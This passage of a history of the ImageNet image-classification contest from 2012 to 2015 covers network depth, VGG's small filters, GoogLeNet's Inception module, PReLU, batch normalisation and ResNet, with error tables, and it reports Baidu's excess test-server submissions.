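| Both enlargements | 10.0 | 38.3 | 16.9 |

Removing layers 3 and 4 added 4.0 points to the top-5 error, and removing layers 6 and 7 added 4.3. Zeiler and Fergus call the second increase slight, though it is nearly as large as the fall in the winning error that year. Removing all four layers added 32 points, far more than the two increases combined. They concluded that a network needs a minimum depth and that no single part is essential.

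Removing layers 3 and 4 from an AlexNet that already lacks layers 6 and 7 raises the error from 22.4 to 50.1 percent. The loss of weights can hardly explain this rise, because the layer sizes imply a drop only from about 11.5 million weights to about 10 million.

The last two rows show overfitting. Enlarging the fully connected layers of the widened network cut its training error from 18.8 to 10.0 percent but raised its error on new images. Adding filters to the convolutional layers alone had helped by half a point.

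The features also worked outside the contest. Zeiler and Fergus kept the first seven layers fixed and retrained only the last one on Caltech-256, an older set of photographs in 256 categories, after removing images also found in ImageNet's training set. With 60 training images per category, accuracy was 74.2 percent, compared with 55.2 percent for the best earlier method and 38.8 percent for the same kind of network trained on Caltech-256 alone. Progress on the contest therefore did not come only from familiarity with its photographs. On PASCAL, however, a set of fuller scenes that often contain several objects, the network scored 79.0 percent, against 82.2 percent for the leading PASCAL entry.

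### Clarifai's single network

Clarifai's best single network had an error of 12.5 percent, lower than that of any other team's ensemble. Averaging several networks reduced the error to 11.7 percent, while a different combination reduced it only to 12.2 percent.

The Toronto team's single network had an error of 18.2 percent on the validation images in 2012. The best single network's error fell 5.7 points in a year, more than the winning score's 4.7, so better individual networks account for the whole improvement.

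The reason Clarifai's network was better is much less clear. With the paper's changes, a single network still had an error of 16.1 percent on the test images, 3.6 points higher than Clarifai's. Clarifai's description on the results page mentions random crops, mirror images, dropout and ten days of training on one GPU, all of which resemble the paper's methods. It omits the layer sizes and the number of crops used at test time. Extra crops could explain part of the difference, since Adobe's team lowered its error from 16.0 to 15.2 percent by adding nine crops around the most eye-catching parts of each image. The visualisations probably helped Clarifai choose a good design, but the published experiments account for only a small part of the gain.

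### The spread of convolutional networks

Only one of six teams used a convolutional network for classification in 2012, compared with 16 of 18 in 2013. Nine teams beat the 16.4 percent top-5 error that AlexNet had achieved using only the provided training data, with 24 entries between them.

| Team | Best error, provided data (%) | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | 11.7 | Several large networks |
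| NUS | 13.0 | Networks combined with hand-designed features |
| ZF (New York University) | 13.5 | Five networks of four designs |
| Andrew Howard | 13.6 | More varied crops, colours and image resolutions |
| OverFeat (New York University) | 14.2 | Seven networks, run at several scales |
| Amsterdam and Euvision | 14.3 | Several networks with 76 million weights |
| Adobe and Illinois | 15.2 | Six networks and extra crops |
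| VGG (Oxford) | 15.2 | One network and a layered Fisher-vector system |
| CognitiveVision (Microsoft and Harbin) | 16.1 | Broad categories learned before narrow ones |

ZF and Howard were only 44 images apart, too close to rank with confidence.

The typical team improved more than the winner did. The median of each team's best top-5 error using only the provided data fell 9.4 points, from 27.0 percent in 2012 to 17.6 percent in 2013. Many of the teams were new, but returning teams also improved. After adopting convolutional networks, Oxford went from 27.0 to 15.2 percent and Amsterdam from 29.6 to 14.3. The Tokyo laboratory that came second in 2012 kept using Fisher vectors and improved only from 26.2 to 24.4. These results are comparable because both contests used the same data.

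Copying the Toronto method was fairly easy. The Singapore team thanked Krizhevsky for sharing code, and a Berkeley team entered an open-source reproduction of AlexNet that had an error of 19.2 percent with one network. Several teams trained on a single GPU. Amsterdam and Euvision ran one of their entries on an iPhone 5s at two images per second, with an error of 16.6 percent, almost as low as that of the previous year's winning ensemble.

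Hand-designed features still helped when combined with convolutional networks. Oxford's network alone had an error of 17.7 percent and its Fisher-vector system 23.1, but together they reached 15.2, presumably because they made different mistakes. The Singapore team's networks had an error of 15.0 percent. Adding hand-designed features reduced this to 14.0, and adjusting the combined predictions for each image, using similar images with known labels, reduced it to 13.3. Retraining with the validation images included lowered the team's final error to 13.0. Its hand-designed system alone had an error of 22.4 percent, the best result without a convolutional network and 3.8 points lower than the best such result of 2012.

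That system also beat several of the convolutional networks. The best entries from two teams linked to Orange Labs in Beijing had errors of 25.2 percent. Trimps-Soushen, which won in 2016, had an error of 26.2 percent, no better than Tokyo's Fisher vectors the year before. A team from Saint Petersburg reached 20.9 percent by averaging its networks. When it replaced one network's softmax layer with a different classifier, the error was 99.5 percent, the same as random guessing.

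## 2014: GoogLeNet and VGG bring deeper networks

The winning error fell from 11.7 percent in 2013 to 6.66 percent in 2014, a relative reduction of 43 percent. A Google team won with a network called GoogLeNet. VGG, the Visual Geometry Group at the University of Oxford, came second with 7.33 percent, and a Microsoft Research team came third with 8.06 percent, using a design called SPP-net. AlexNet had eight layers with adjustable weights, whereas VGG's networks had 16 or 19 and GoogLeNet had 22.

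The organizers closed submissions on 15 August and released the results three days later (ImageNet, 2014). Russakovsky and colleagues count 36 teams, up from 24 in 2013, and 123 entries across the contest's three tasks. The table shows the seven best teams in classification. All scores come from the test images except GoogLeNet's single-network score, which comes from the validation images.

| Team | One network (%) | Best entry (%) | Networks in best entry |
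|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (Google) | 7.9 | 6.66 | 7 |
| VGG (Oxford) | 8.4 | 7.33 | 7 |
| MSRA (Microsoft Research) | 9.1 | 8.06 | 11 |
| Andrew Howard | not submitted | 8.11 | 6 |
| DeeperVision | 10.5 | 9.51 | not stated |
| NUS-BST (Singapore and Samsung) | 10.9 | 9.79 | 3, plus hand-designed features |
| TTIC and Ecole Centrale Paris | 10.6 | 10.22 | 2 |

The 99.9 percent confidence intervals for GoogLeNet and VGG do not overlap, so chance does not explain GoogLeNet's lead. Microsoft's and Howard's error counts differed by only 51 images. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), the GoogLeNet paper, gives Microsoft's error as 7.35 percent, but ImageNet's results page lists it as 8.06 percent.

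VGG won the localisation task with an error of 25.3 percent, ahead of GoogLeNet's 26.4. In that task a guess counts only if the label is right and the box around the object overlaps the true box by more than half. VGG replaced the last layer of its 16-layer network with one that predicts the box's centre coordinates, width and height for each category. The VGG entry that won localisation had a classification error of 7.4 percent, compared with 12.7 and 14.8 percent for Google's two localisation entries. Google's winning classification entry did not predict object locations.

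### VGG's small filters

AlexNet's first layer used 11 × 11 filters, and Zeiler and Fergus reduced these to 7 × 7. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) used 3 × 3 filters in nearly every convolutional layer.

Small filters can cover a large area if there are enough layers of them. A first-layer filter responds to a 3 × 3 patch of pixels. A second-layer filter takes in a 3 × 3 block of those responses, whose patches overlap and together span 5 × 5 pixels. A third layer extends this to 7 × 7. Suppose every layer has C filters and receives C inputs per position. The weights are then

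three 3 × 3 layers: 3 × (3 × 3 × C × C) = 27C²

one 7 × 7 layer: 7 × 7 × C × C = 49C²

With 256 input and output channels per layer, a stack of three 3 × 3 convolutional layers has about 1.8 million weights, while a single 7 × 7 layer has about 3.2 million, or 81 percent more. The stack also applies three rectifiers instead of one. Without rectifiers between them, the three layers could only compute what a single 7 × 7 layer can.

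Two experiments support VGG's design of stacked 3 × 3 layers with a rectifier after each. Simonyan and Zisserman replaced each pair of 3 × 3 layers in their 13-layer network with one 5 × 5 layer, and the top-1 error was 7 percent higher, although the 5 × 5 layers had more weights. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) replaced Google's 5 × 5 layers with pairs of 3 × 3 layers. Top-1 accuracy was 77.2 percent with a rectifier after both layers of each pair and 76.2 percent with a rectifier after only the second.

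### How much the extra layers helped

Simonyan and Zisserman then trained networks of increasing depth, keeping the three fully connected layers the same. The errors below are for single networks on the validation images. For the last column, they randomly resized the training images so that the shorter side was between 256 and 512 pixels.

| Layers with weights | Weights (millions) | Top-5 error, one training size (%) | Top-5 error, varied sizes (%) |
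|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 133 | 10.4 | not reported |
| 13 | 133 | 9.9 | not reported |
| 16, including three 1 × 1 layers | 134 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| 16, all convolutions 3 × 3 | 138 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 19 | 144 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

Going from 11 to 16 layers lowered the error by 1.6 percentage points, and three more layers made almost no difference. Varying the sizes of the training images lowered it by a further 0.6 to 1.0 points. Adding AlexNet's normalisation step to the 11-layer network did not help, giving an error of 10.5 percent instead of 10.4.

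VGG's shallowest network, with 11 layers, already had a much lower error than the previous year's networks. Clarifai's best single network had an error of 12.5 percent, and the best one in Zeiler and Fergus's paper had 16.0. The 11-layer network beat Zeiler and Fergus's by 5.6 points with only three more layers, so something besides depth must have helped. The small filters may have contributed, and so may the testing method. VGG ran its networks across the whole photograph and averaged the predictions from every position, while Zeiler and Fergus had used ten crops.

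The choice of crops alone can reduce error by more than a percentage point. In *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition*, the paper on Microsoft's entry, He, Zhang and colleagues (2014) retrained the smaller of Zeiler and Fergus's networks and got an error of 14.8 percent, compared with the 16.5 percent Zeiler and Fergus had reported. He and colleagues attribute the improvement to taking the corner crops from the corners of the entire photograph rather than its central square.

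Deeper networks were harder to train because badly chosen random starting weights make the learning signal unstable as it passes through many layers, which can stall training. Simonyan and Zisserman therefore trained the 11-layer network first and used its first four convolutional layers and its fully connected layers to initialize the deeper networks. After submitting the paper, they found that a better rule for choosing random weights made this step unnecessary. Each VGG network took two to three weeks to train on four GPUs, compared with five to six days on two GPUs for AlexNet.

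### VGG's 6.8 percent

Simonyan and Zisserman's paper also reports an error of 6.8 percent, only slightly above GoogLeNet's, but the team reached it after the contest. VGG's contest entry, an average of seven networks, had an error of 7.3 percent. By the deadline, the team had trained most of its networks at a single image size, and in the one network with varied sizes it had retrained only the fully connected layers. After the contest, the team finished training a 16-layer and a 19-layer network on varied sizes. Averaging those two gave an error of 7.0 percent on the test images, and adding predictions from 150 crops per image lowered it to 6.8 percent.

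By then the organisers had published the winning score, and every other team could have used the extra time too. A top-5 error of 6.8 percent would still have come second.

The paper's claim that VGG had the best single network, with an error of 7.0 percent against GoogLeNet's 7.9, also relies on a VGG result from after the contest. The single network that VGG entered in August had an error of 8.4 percent.

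VGG's networks did very well on other sets of photographs. With only its final classifier retrained, the 19-layer network reached 85.1 percent accuracy on Caltech-256, where Zeiler and Fergus's network had reached 74.2. On PASCAL, whose photographs show fuller scenes, the score rose from 79.0 to 89.0 percent. The team published the weights of its two best networks, and other groups soon used them to find objects and write captions.

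### The Inception module

GoogLeNet is less uniform than VGG. Its building block, the Inception module, applies filters of three sizes (1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5) and a pooling step to the same input, then stacks the outputs for the next module. This lets the network respond to both small and large patterns at the same stage.

A 1 × 1 filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers at a single position in the grid. Each position holds one number for every filter in the previous layer. Sixteen 1 × 1 filters can therefore condense 192 numbers per position into 16. *Network In Network* (2013), by Min Lin, Qiang Chen and Shuicheng Yan of the Singapore team that came second in 2013, used such filters to let a network combine its features in more complex ways. Szegedy and colleagues used them mainly to save computation, by condensing the input before the 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters, which need more computation.

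The first Inception module shows how much this saves. It receives 192 numbers at each position of a 28 × 28 grid.

| Part of the module | Weights with 1 × 1 reductions | Weights without |
|---|---|---|
| 64 filters of 1 × 1 | 192 × 64 = 12,288 | 12,288 |
| 128 filters of 3 × 3 | 192 × 96 + 9 × 96 × 128 = 129,024 | 9 × 192 × 128 = 221,184 |
| 32 filters of 5 × 5 | 192 × 16 + 25 × 16 × 32 = 15,872 | 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 |
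| Pooling | 192 × 32 = 6,144 | 0 |
| Total | 163,328 | 387,072 |

The reductions remove 58 percent of the weights, mostly from the 5 × 5 filters. Since the module uses every weight once at each of the 784 positions, the number of multiplications also falls by 58 percent, from about 303 million to 128 million. The module also outputs 256 numbers per position instead of 416. Without reductions, the pooling step would pass on all 192 of its inputs, so each module would be wider than the one before and the amount of computation would grow quickly.

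### GoogLeNet's size compared with AlexNet's

GoogLeNet consists of three ordinary convolutional layers, nine Inception modules with two layers each, and a final classification layer. Its filter sizes imply about 7.0 million weights, roughly a ninth of AlexNet's 61 million.

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that GoogLeNet had 12 times fewer weights than AlexNet, and their 2015 paper puts the number at 5 million. *Learning to Play* (2026) still repeats the factor of 12. That factor does not match the original paper's list of layers, which adds up to nearly 7 million weights, the figure given in *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018).

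The saving comes entirely from the fully connected layers, which hold 58.6 million of AlexNet's weights. GoogLeNet instead averages each of its last 1,024 grids of responses to one number and connects these numbers directly to the 1,000 categories, which takes about a million weights. Szegedy and colleagues found that the averaging also lowered the top-1 error by about 0.6 points. GoogLeNet's convolutional layers have about 6 million weights, more than twice as many as AlexNet's.

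GoogLeNet has fewer weights than AlexNet but takes more computation to run, although *The History Began from AlexNet* says it takes less. GoogLeNet needs about 1.5 billion multiplications per crop, while AlexNet's layer dimensions imply about 0.7 billion. VGG's 16-layer network needs far more than either, about 15.5 billion by the same calculation.

To help train 22 layers, Szegedy and colleagues attached two small extra classifiers partway up the network. The training error was

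total = main + 0.3 × first extra + 0.3 × second extra

The team added the extra classifiers to give the early layers a stronger learning signal, and removed them for testing. In their 2015 paper, Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers probably did not help in this way. In the later networks, an extra classifier did not speed up early training and only raised accuracy slightly near the end of training. Removing the lower of the two extra classifiers did no harm. Szegedy and colleagues thought the classifiers worked by reducing overfitting instead.

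It is also unclear how much the Inception module itself lowered the error. The 2014 paper mentions "modest gains" over a reference design in early experiments but gives no figures. It derives the module from a theory about sparse networks, in which each unit connects to only a few others, but warns that the theory may not explain the module's success. The 2015 paper attributes much of the gain to the 1 × 1 reductions.

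### From one run to 1,008

Szegedy and colleagues measured the effect of averaging on the error for the validation images. They resized each photograph to four sizes and cut three squares from each, at the left, centre and right (or the top, centre and bottom of an upright picture). From every square they took the four corners, the centre and a shrunken copy of the whole square, plus the mirror images of all six. This made 4 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 144 crops per photograph.

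| Networks | Crops per network | Runs per photograph | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.07 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.15 |
| 1 | 144 | 144 | 7.89 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 8.09 |
| 7 | 10 | 70 | 7.62 |
| 7 | 144 | 1,008 | 6.67 |

A single GoogLeNet, run once per image, made fewer errors than Clarifai's ensemble did in 2013. A comparable AlexNet run had an error rate of about 19.5 percent, so single-run error roughly halved in two years.

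The extra crops alone lowered the error by 2.2 points, and the six extra networks alone lowered it by 2.0. Together they lowered it by 3.4 points rather than 4.2, presumably because they correct some of the same mistakes. Going from ten crops per network to the full set took 938 additional runs and lowered the error by less than one point. With only ten crops each, though, the seven networks would have scored about 7.6 percent and finished behind VGG.

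The seven GoogLeNet networks all started from the same random weights, which the team says was mainly an oversight. One network was wider than the rest, and the sampling and order of the training images differed between networks. Different starting weights might have made the networks' mistakes more varied and increased the gain from averaging.

### Shallower networks at 8.1 percent

Two teams with much shallower networks finished only 1.4 points behind GoogLeNet. Microsoft's best single network and the one on which Howard based his entry each had seven convolutional layers, compared with five in AlexNet. Both teams had an error of about 8.1 percent, 3.6 points below Clarifai's winning score in 2013. Much of the year's improvement was therefore possible without 16 or more layers.

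The new part of Microsoft's design was spatial pyramid pooling. Convolutional layers can process an image of any size, but a fully connected layer needs a fixed number of inputs, so most teams cropped every photograph to the same size. SPP-net instead divides the last convolutional layer's output into grids of 6 × 6, 3 × 3, 2 × 2 and 1 × 1 cells and keeps each filter's strongest response in every cell. This gives 50 numbers per filter, whatever the image's size. Fisher-vector systems had used a similar idea, describing the whole image and its thirds separately.

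He and colleagues reported the error at most stages of development, starting from a version of the OverFeat network of 2013.

| Stage | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|
| Five convolutional layers | 13.5 |
| Seven convolutional layers | 12.0 |
| Pyramid pooling added | 11.1 |
| Trained at two image sizes | 10.95 |
| Tested on 98 views at six sizes | 9.1 |
| Several networks averaged (test images) | 8.2 |
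| Networks tuned further on the validation images (test images) | 8.06 |

The two extra layers lowered the error by 1.5 percentage points, pyramid pooling by 0.9, and averaging over views and networks by about 2.7. The gain from pyramid pooling did not come merely from added weights, since in a smaller network, a version with 30 cells lowered the error from 14.8 to 14.0 percent with fewer weights than the original.

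Howard entered alone and trained his main network for more than six weeks on one GPU. Instead of starting again, he retrained it into separate versions for high- and low-resolution images, each in about a third of the time. His combined networks had an error of 8.9 percent. He then reduced it to 8.1 percent by retraining on the validation images and adjusting predictions using similar labelled photographs, two methods the Singapore team had used in 2013.

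### The rest of the 2014 field

Nine teams using only the contest's images beat Clarifai's 11.7 percent error, as did three teams using outside data. The median error, taking each team's best entry that used only the contest's images, fell from 17.6 to 14.2 percent. It fell less than the winning error did, whereas in 2013 it had fallen more.

Of the 22 teams in the provided-data track, only one, from the University of Isfahan, relied entirely on hand-designed features. Its error was 99.5 percent, no better than chance. A software fault probably caused this, since similar features had won in 2010.

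Russakovsky and colleagues also looked for the categories that remained difficult, using the best result on each category from any entry between 2012 and 2014. By this measure, 121 of the 1,000 categories had no errors, and the average error was 5.4 percent. That average understates the error of any single system, because the best system for each category was chosen after the results were known. The hardest categories still had errors of up to 41 percent. They included shiny or transparent objects such as hooks and water bottles, velvet, and restaurants, which vary greatly in appearance.

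## 2015: ResNet and the earlier results below 5.1 percent

The winning error fell from 6.66 percent in 2014 to 3.57 percent in 2015, a relative reduction of 46 percent. MSRA, the Microsoft Research team that had come third the year before, won with residual networks (ResNets) of up to 152 layers. During the nearly sixteen months between the two sets of results, the contest's server kept scoring submitted systems against the hidden test labels. By the end of February 2015, two teams had published errors below 5.1 percent, the error of one trained person on a sample of the test images.

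| Published | System | Main idea | Top-5 error, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Deep Image, first version (Baidu) | More computing power, sharper images | 5.98 |
| February 2015 | PReLU network (Microsoft) | Learned rectifiers, better starting weights | 4.94 |
| February 2015 | Batch-normalised Inception (Google) | Rescaling responses during training | 4.82 |
| May 2015 | Deep Image, third version (Baidu) | As in January | 4.58 |
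| December 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | Shortcuts around layers | 3.57 |
| December 2015 | ReCeption (Google) | A newer Inception network | 3.58 |

All six scores come from averaging the predictions of several networks. Google's February result accounted for 1.8 of the 3.1 points between the 2014 and 2015 winning scores, so more than half of the 2015 improvement came before ResNet was published. The three companies were openly competing for the lowest figure, and Baidu's team broke the server's rules while doing so.

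### Baidu's Deep Image

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Image*, relied mainly on scale. Their team at the Chinese search company Baidu built a supercomputer to train larger networks on more heavily altered copies of the photographs, and also used higher-resolution images. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) list one Deep Image network with an error of 7.96 percent on images 256 pixels across and another with 7.42 percent on images 512 pixels across.

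The first version of the paper, from mid-January, reported an error of 5.98 percent for the full ensemble. The second reported 5.33 percent and the third, from May, 4.58 percent. The team withdrew the paper in July.

In June 2015, ImageNet announced that the Baidu team had submitted to the test server at least 200 times from at least 30 accounts between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit was two submissions a week, or about 48 over that period. The team had submitted more than 40 times in five days in March. The organisers asked Baidu to stay out of the contest for 12 months, and Ren Wu apologised for what he called a mistake.

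According to the organisers, repeated submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many similar systems and use the test scores to decide what to try next. At an error of 4.58 percent, the standard error is 0.066 points, so the best of 200 equally good systems with independent mistakes would score about 0.18 points better than their average. The real benefit of picking the luckiest system would be smaller, because similar systems share most of their mistakes. Luck of this kind could explain much of Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google, but only a small part of the fall from 5.98 to 4.58 percent. The gain from using test scores to guide later attempts has no such limit, and it also affects the January figure, since the excess submissions had begun in November.

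Baidu's result therefore doesn't belong in a series of comparable scores. Leaving it out doesn't change when the error first fell below 5.1 percent, because Microsoft and Google had both gone below that level three months earlier.

### Microsoft's PReLU network

The first published result below 5.1 percent was the 4.94 percent that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* in February. They changed the rectified linear unit that AlexNet had made standard. An ordinary unit outputs zero for every negative input, so an input of −4 and an input of −1 give the same result. A parametric rectified linear unit (PReLU) multiplies negative inputs by a slope a:

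f(y) = y if y > 0, and a × y if y ≤ 0

The network learns a separate slope for each filter along with its other weights. Each slope starts at 0.25, which turns an input of −4 into −1. A slope of zero gives the ordinary unit.

In a 14-layer test network, the new unit lowered the top-5 error from 13.34 to 12.75 percent. Most of the gain remained when all the filters in a layer shared one slope, which added only 13 parameters and gave an error of 12.87 percent. The learned slopes averaged about 0.6 in the first layer and less than 0.2 in most later layers. Kaiming He and colleagues suggested that the first layer mostly detects edges, and that it helps to know whether an edge runs from dark to light or from light to dark.

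The paper's other contribution was a rule for choosing the random starting weights. Suppose a filter adds up n inputs x, each multiplied by a random weight w with mean zero. The variance of its response y, which measures how widely the responses spread, is

Var(y) = n × Var(w) × E(x²)

where E(x²) is the average squared input. If the inputs come from rectified linear units in the previous layer, about half of them are zero, so E(x²) is half the variance of that layer's responses before rectification. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by ½ × n × Var(w). If this factor is below 1, the signal shrinks at every layer, and if it is above 1, the signal grows. Setting it to exactly 1 gives

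standard deviation of w = √(2/n)

For a 3 × 3 filter with 256 inputs per position, n is 2,304 and the standard deviation is about 0.029. AlexNet had used 0.01 throughout. He and colleagues calculated that in one of VGG's ten-convolution designs, a constant 0.01 would shrink the learning signal to about 1/17,000 of its proper size as it passed back from the tenth layer to the second. This explains why the VGG team had to train a shallow network first.

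An earlier rule, Xavier initialisation, did not account for the rectifiers and used √(1/n), so the variance halves at every layer. A 22-layer network still learned under this rule, though more slowly at first. A 30-layer network learned with the new rule but not at all with Xavier initialisation.

But the 30-layer network had an error of 16.59 percent, against 13.34 percent for the 14-layer one. The Microsoft team also tried adding three to nine layers to a larger network, and this raised both training and test errors during the first 20 passes through the images. The team stopped those runs early to save time, and for the final system it added filters instead of layers.

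| System | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|
| VGG's best single network | 7.1 |
| Microsoft's 19-layer network, ordinary rectifiers | 6.51 |
| The same with PReLU | 6.28 |
| Three more layers | 6.27 |
| 50 to 75 percent more filters in most layers | 5.71 |
| Six networks averaged (test images) | 4.94 |

The learned slopes account for only 0.2 points of the improvement, although the network is named after them. Extra filters lowered the error by 0.6 points at 2.3 times the computation, and averaging lowered it by about 0.8 points. He and colleagues attributed most of the first drop, from 7.1 to 6.51 percent, to training all the layers together from the start, which the new starting weights made possible, but they did not test this directly. In the 14-layer network, which could learn under either rule for setting the starting weights, the choice of rule changed the error by only 0.1 points.

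The error was lower than that of the team's 2014 entry in 824 of the 1,000 categories and higher in 49. The system made no mistakes in 113 categories but missed 49 percent of the letter openers.

### Google's batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy published their result later the same month. They were trying to make training faster. Every update changes all the layers at once, so each layer has to adjust to inputs whose typical size and spread keep shifting. They called this internal covariate shift. Before their method, teams dealt with it by keeping updates small and choosing the starting weights carefully.

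Batch normalisation rescales the responses of each filter during training. For every batch of images, it collects the filter's responses x at all positions in all the images and calculates their mean μ and variance σ². It then computes

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the responses are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the variance is 5, so the rescaled values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Doubling the filter's weights would change the responses to 4, 8, 12 and 16, but the rescaled values would stay the same. Large updates are therefore much less likely to make the numbers in the network explode.

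The network learns γ and β for each filter. These parameters can set a different mean and spread, or undo the rescaling if the original values worked better. At test time the network uses a fixed mean and variance from the training images, so its prediction for one photograph does not depend on the others in the batch.

Google's researchers tested the method on a GoogLeNet variant with 13.6 million weights. In the table, accuracy means top-1 accuracy on the validation images, using one crop per image.

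| Network | Updates to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without batch normalisation | 31.0 million | 72.2 |
| Batch normalisation added | 13.3 million | 72.7 |
| Also 5 times the step size, other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0 |
| Also 30 times the step size, other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8 |

Batch normalisation alone more than halved the number of updates needed but hardly changed the final accuracy. The larger gain came with bigger steps. At five times its usual step size, the original network failed because its weights grew too large for the computer to represent. The "other changes" included removing dropout, altering the colours of the training images less and shuffling the images more thoroughly. The shuffling alone improved accuracy by about 1 percent, so the table's last two rows do not measure batch normalisation by itself.

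These experiments are stronger evidence for the speed-up than for its explanation. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the inputs to a typical unit stayed more stable with batch normalisation, and the network learned faster. The stability could plausibly have caused the faster learning, but this result does not establish that it did.

On a single crop, the best batch-normalised network had a top-5 error of 7.82 percent, against 10.07 percent for GoogLeNet. With 144 crops, the batch-normalised network's error was 5.82 percent, and averaging the predictions of six such networks reduced it to 4.9 percent on the validation images and 4.82 percent on the test images. Some of the improvement over GoogLeNet may come from size, since the batch-normalised network had nearly twice as many weights.

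### Why deeper plain networks did worse

The four researchers who developed the PReLU network also built Microsoft's winning entry in the 2015 contest, starting from the problem they had met with 30 layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) called this problem degradation in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They first demonstrated it on CIFAR-10, the set of small images that the Toronto team had used to test its rectifiers. They trained "plain" networks, which simply stack layers, with 20 and 56 layers. The 56-layer network made more errors on both the training and test images.

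The deeper network's extra errors on the training images come from the training procedure, not from overfitting or a lack of capacity. One could copy the shallow network's layers into the deeper one and set each extra layer to pass its input on unchanged. The two networks would then make exactly the same predictions, so a solution at least as good as the shallow network's always exists, but the training procedure fails to find it.

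On ImageNet, the 34-layer plain network also had higher training error than the 18-layer one. Kaiming He and colleagues checked whether the learning signal was fading on its way back through the layers, a common problem in deep networks. They thought this unlikely, because both networks used batch normalisation and the signal kept a healthy size throughout. Training for three times as long did not help either. They guessed that deep plain networks might learn extremely slowly, but did not establish the cause.

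### Residual blocks

The remedy was to make "change nothing" easy to learn. A residual block takes an input x, passes it through two or three layers that compute some function F(x), and then adds the input back:

y = F(x) + x

A shortcut connection carries the input x around the block's layers and adds it to their output, F(x). In the simplest block, F consists of two 3 × 3 convolutional layers with a rectifier between them, and another rectifier follows the addition. Suppose the input at one position is 5 and the ideal output is 5.2. Plain layers have to produce 5.2 from weighted sums, whereas the layers in a residual block only need to produce 0.2. If the ideal output equals the input, training only has to push the block's weights towards zero.

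The shortcuts add no weights and almost no computation, so He and colleagues could compare networks that differed only in whether they had shortcuts. The table gives top-1 errors on the validation images, measured with ten crops.

| Layers | Without shortcuts (%) | With shortcuts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

Increasing the depth from 18 to 34 layers raised the top-1 error by 0.6 points in networks without shortcuts and lowered it by 2.8 points in networks with them. Adding shortcuts to the 34-layer network reduced its top-5 error from 10.02 to 7.76 percent. At 18 layers, shortcuts made training faster but hardly changed the final error, which fits the idea that they solve a problem specific to deep networks.

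Where a block has more outputs than inputs, the shortcut cannot simply copy x. He and colleagues either padded x with zeros or used learned 1 × 1 filters to match the sizes. Using learned filters on every shortcut instead of zero padding lowered the 34-layer network's top-1 error from 25.03 to 24.19 percent, a small gain compared with the gain from adding shortcuts.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" also reports how strongly the layers responded on CIFAR-10. The responses were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in deeper residual networks. Each block therefore seems to make a modest correction to its input, as the design intended.

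Highway networks, which other researchers published earlier in 2015, also had shortcuts that carried inputs around layers. Those shortcuts used learned gates that could close, whereas ResNet's are always open. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer highway network did worse than a 19-layer one, while ResNet's test error fell from 8.75 percent with 20 layers to 6.97 with 56 and 6.43 with 110. A ResNet with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty, getting fewer than 0.1 percent of the training images wrong, but its test error was 7.93 percent, probably because such a large network overfitted the small training set.

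### From 34 layers to 152

For the deepest ImageNet networks, the Microsoft team used a cheaper block. A 1 × 1 layer condenses 256 numbers per position to 64, a 3 × 3 layer works on those 64, and another 1 × 1 layer expands them to 256 again. The weights are

(256 × 64) + (9 × 64 × 64) + (64 × 256) = 69,632

Two 3 × 3 layers, each with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, have 73,728 weights in total. The three-layer block has slightly fewer weights but outputs four times as many values.

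| Layers | Multiplications per crop (billions) | Top-5 error, ten crops (%) | Top-5 error, several image sizes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 3.6 | 7.46 | 5.71 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 6.71 | 5.25 |
| 101 | 7.6 | 6.05 | 4.60 |
| 152 | 11.3 | 5.71 | 4.49 |

All the errors in this table come from single networks on the validation images. The 34-layer ResNet matched the best single PReLU network at 5.71 percent with about a fifteenth of the computation. Even the 152-layer ResNet needed less computation than VGG's 19-layer network, which takes 19.6 billion multiplications. The gains shrank with depth, and going from 101 to 152 layers lowered the error by only 0.1 percentage points in the more thorough test.

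The winning entry, which had an error of 3.57 percent on the test images, averaged the predictions of six ResNets of different depths, only two of which had 152 layers. The result is often credited to the 152-layer network, whose own error was 4.49 percent on the validation images. If the two sets of images were equally hard, averaging lowered the error by about 0.9 points, and the 152-layer network entered alone would have come second to ReCeption among entries using only the contest's images.

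The networks also used both of February's advances. Every convolutional layer had batch normalisation, and the starting weights followed the rule from the PReLU paper. They used ordinary rectifiers rather than PReLUs, and no dropout.

### The 2015 field

Teams had until 13 November to submit, and the organisers announced the results on 10 December. They included the first contest results below 5.1 percent, ten months after the first such results were published. Five teams scored below 5.1 percent using only the contest's images. Microsoft and Google came first and second, followed by Trimps-Soushen with 4.58 percent, Qualcomm with 4.87 and VUNO with 5.03. Nine teams beat GoogLeNet's winning score from 2014. The median of the teams' best errors fell from 14.2 percent in 2014 to 7.2 percent, a slightly larger relative reduction than in the winning error.

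Batch normalisation had spread quickly. Several teams mention it in their descriptions on ImageNet's results page, including Qualcomm and the two-person team JHL. JHL averaged the predictions of five batch-normalised GoogLeNets, each run once per photograph, and had an error of 7.12 percent. Google's seven original networks, also run once per photograph, had reached 8.09 percent on the validation images.

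### Google's near tie with ResNet

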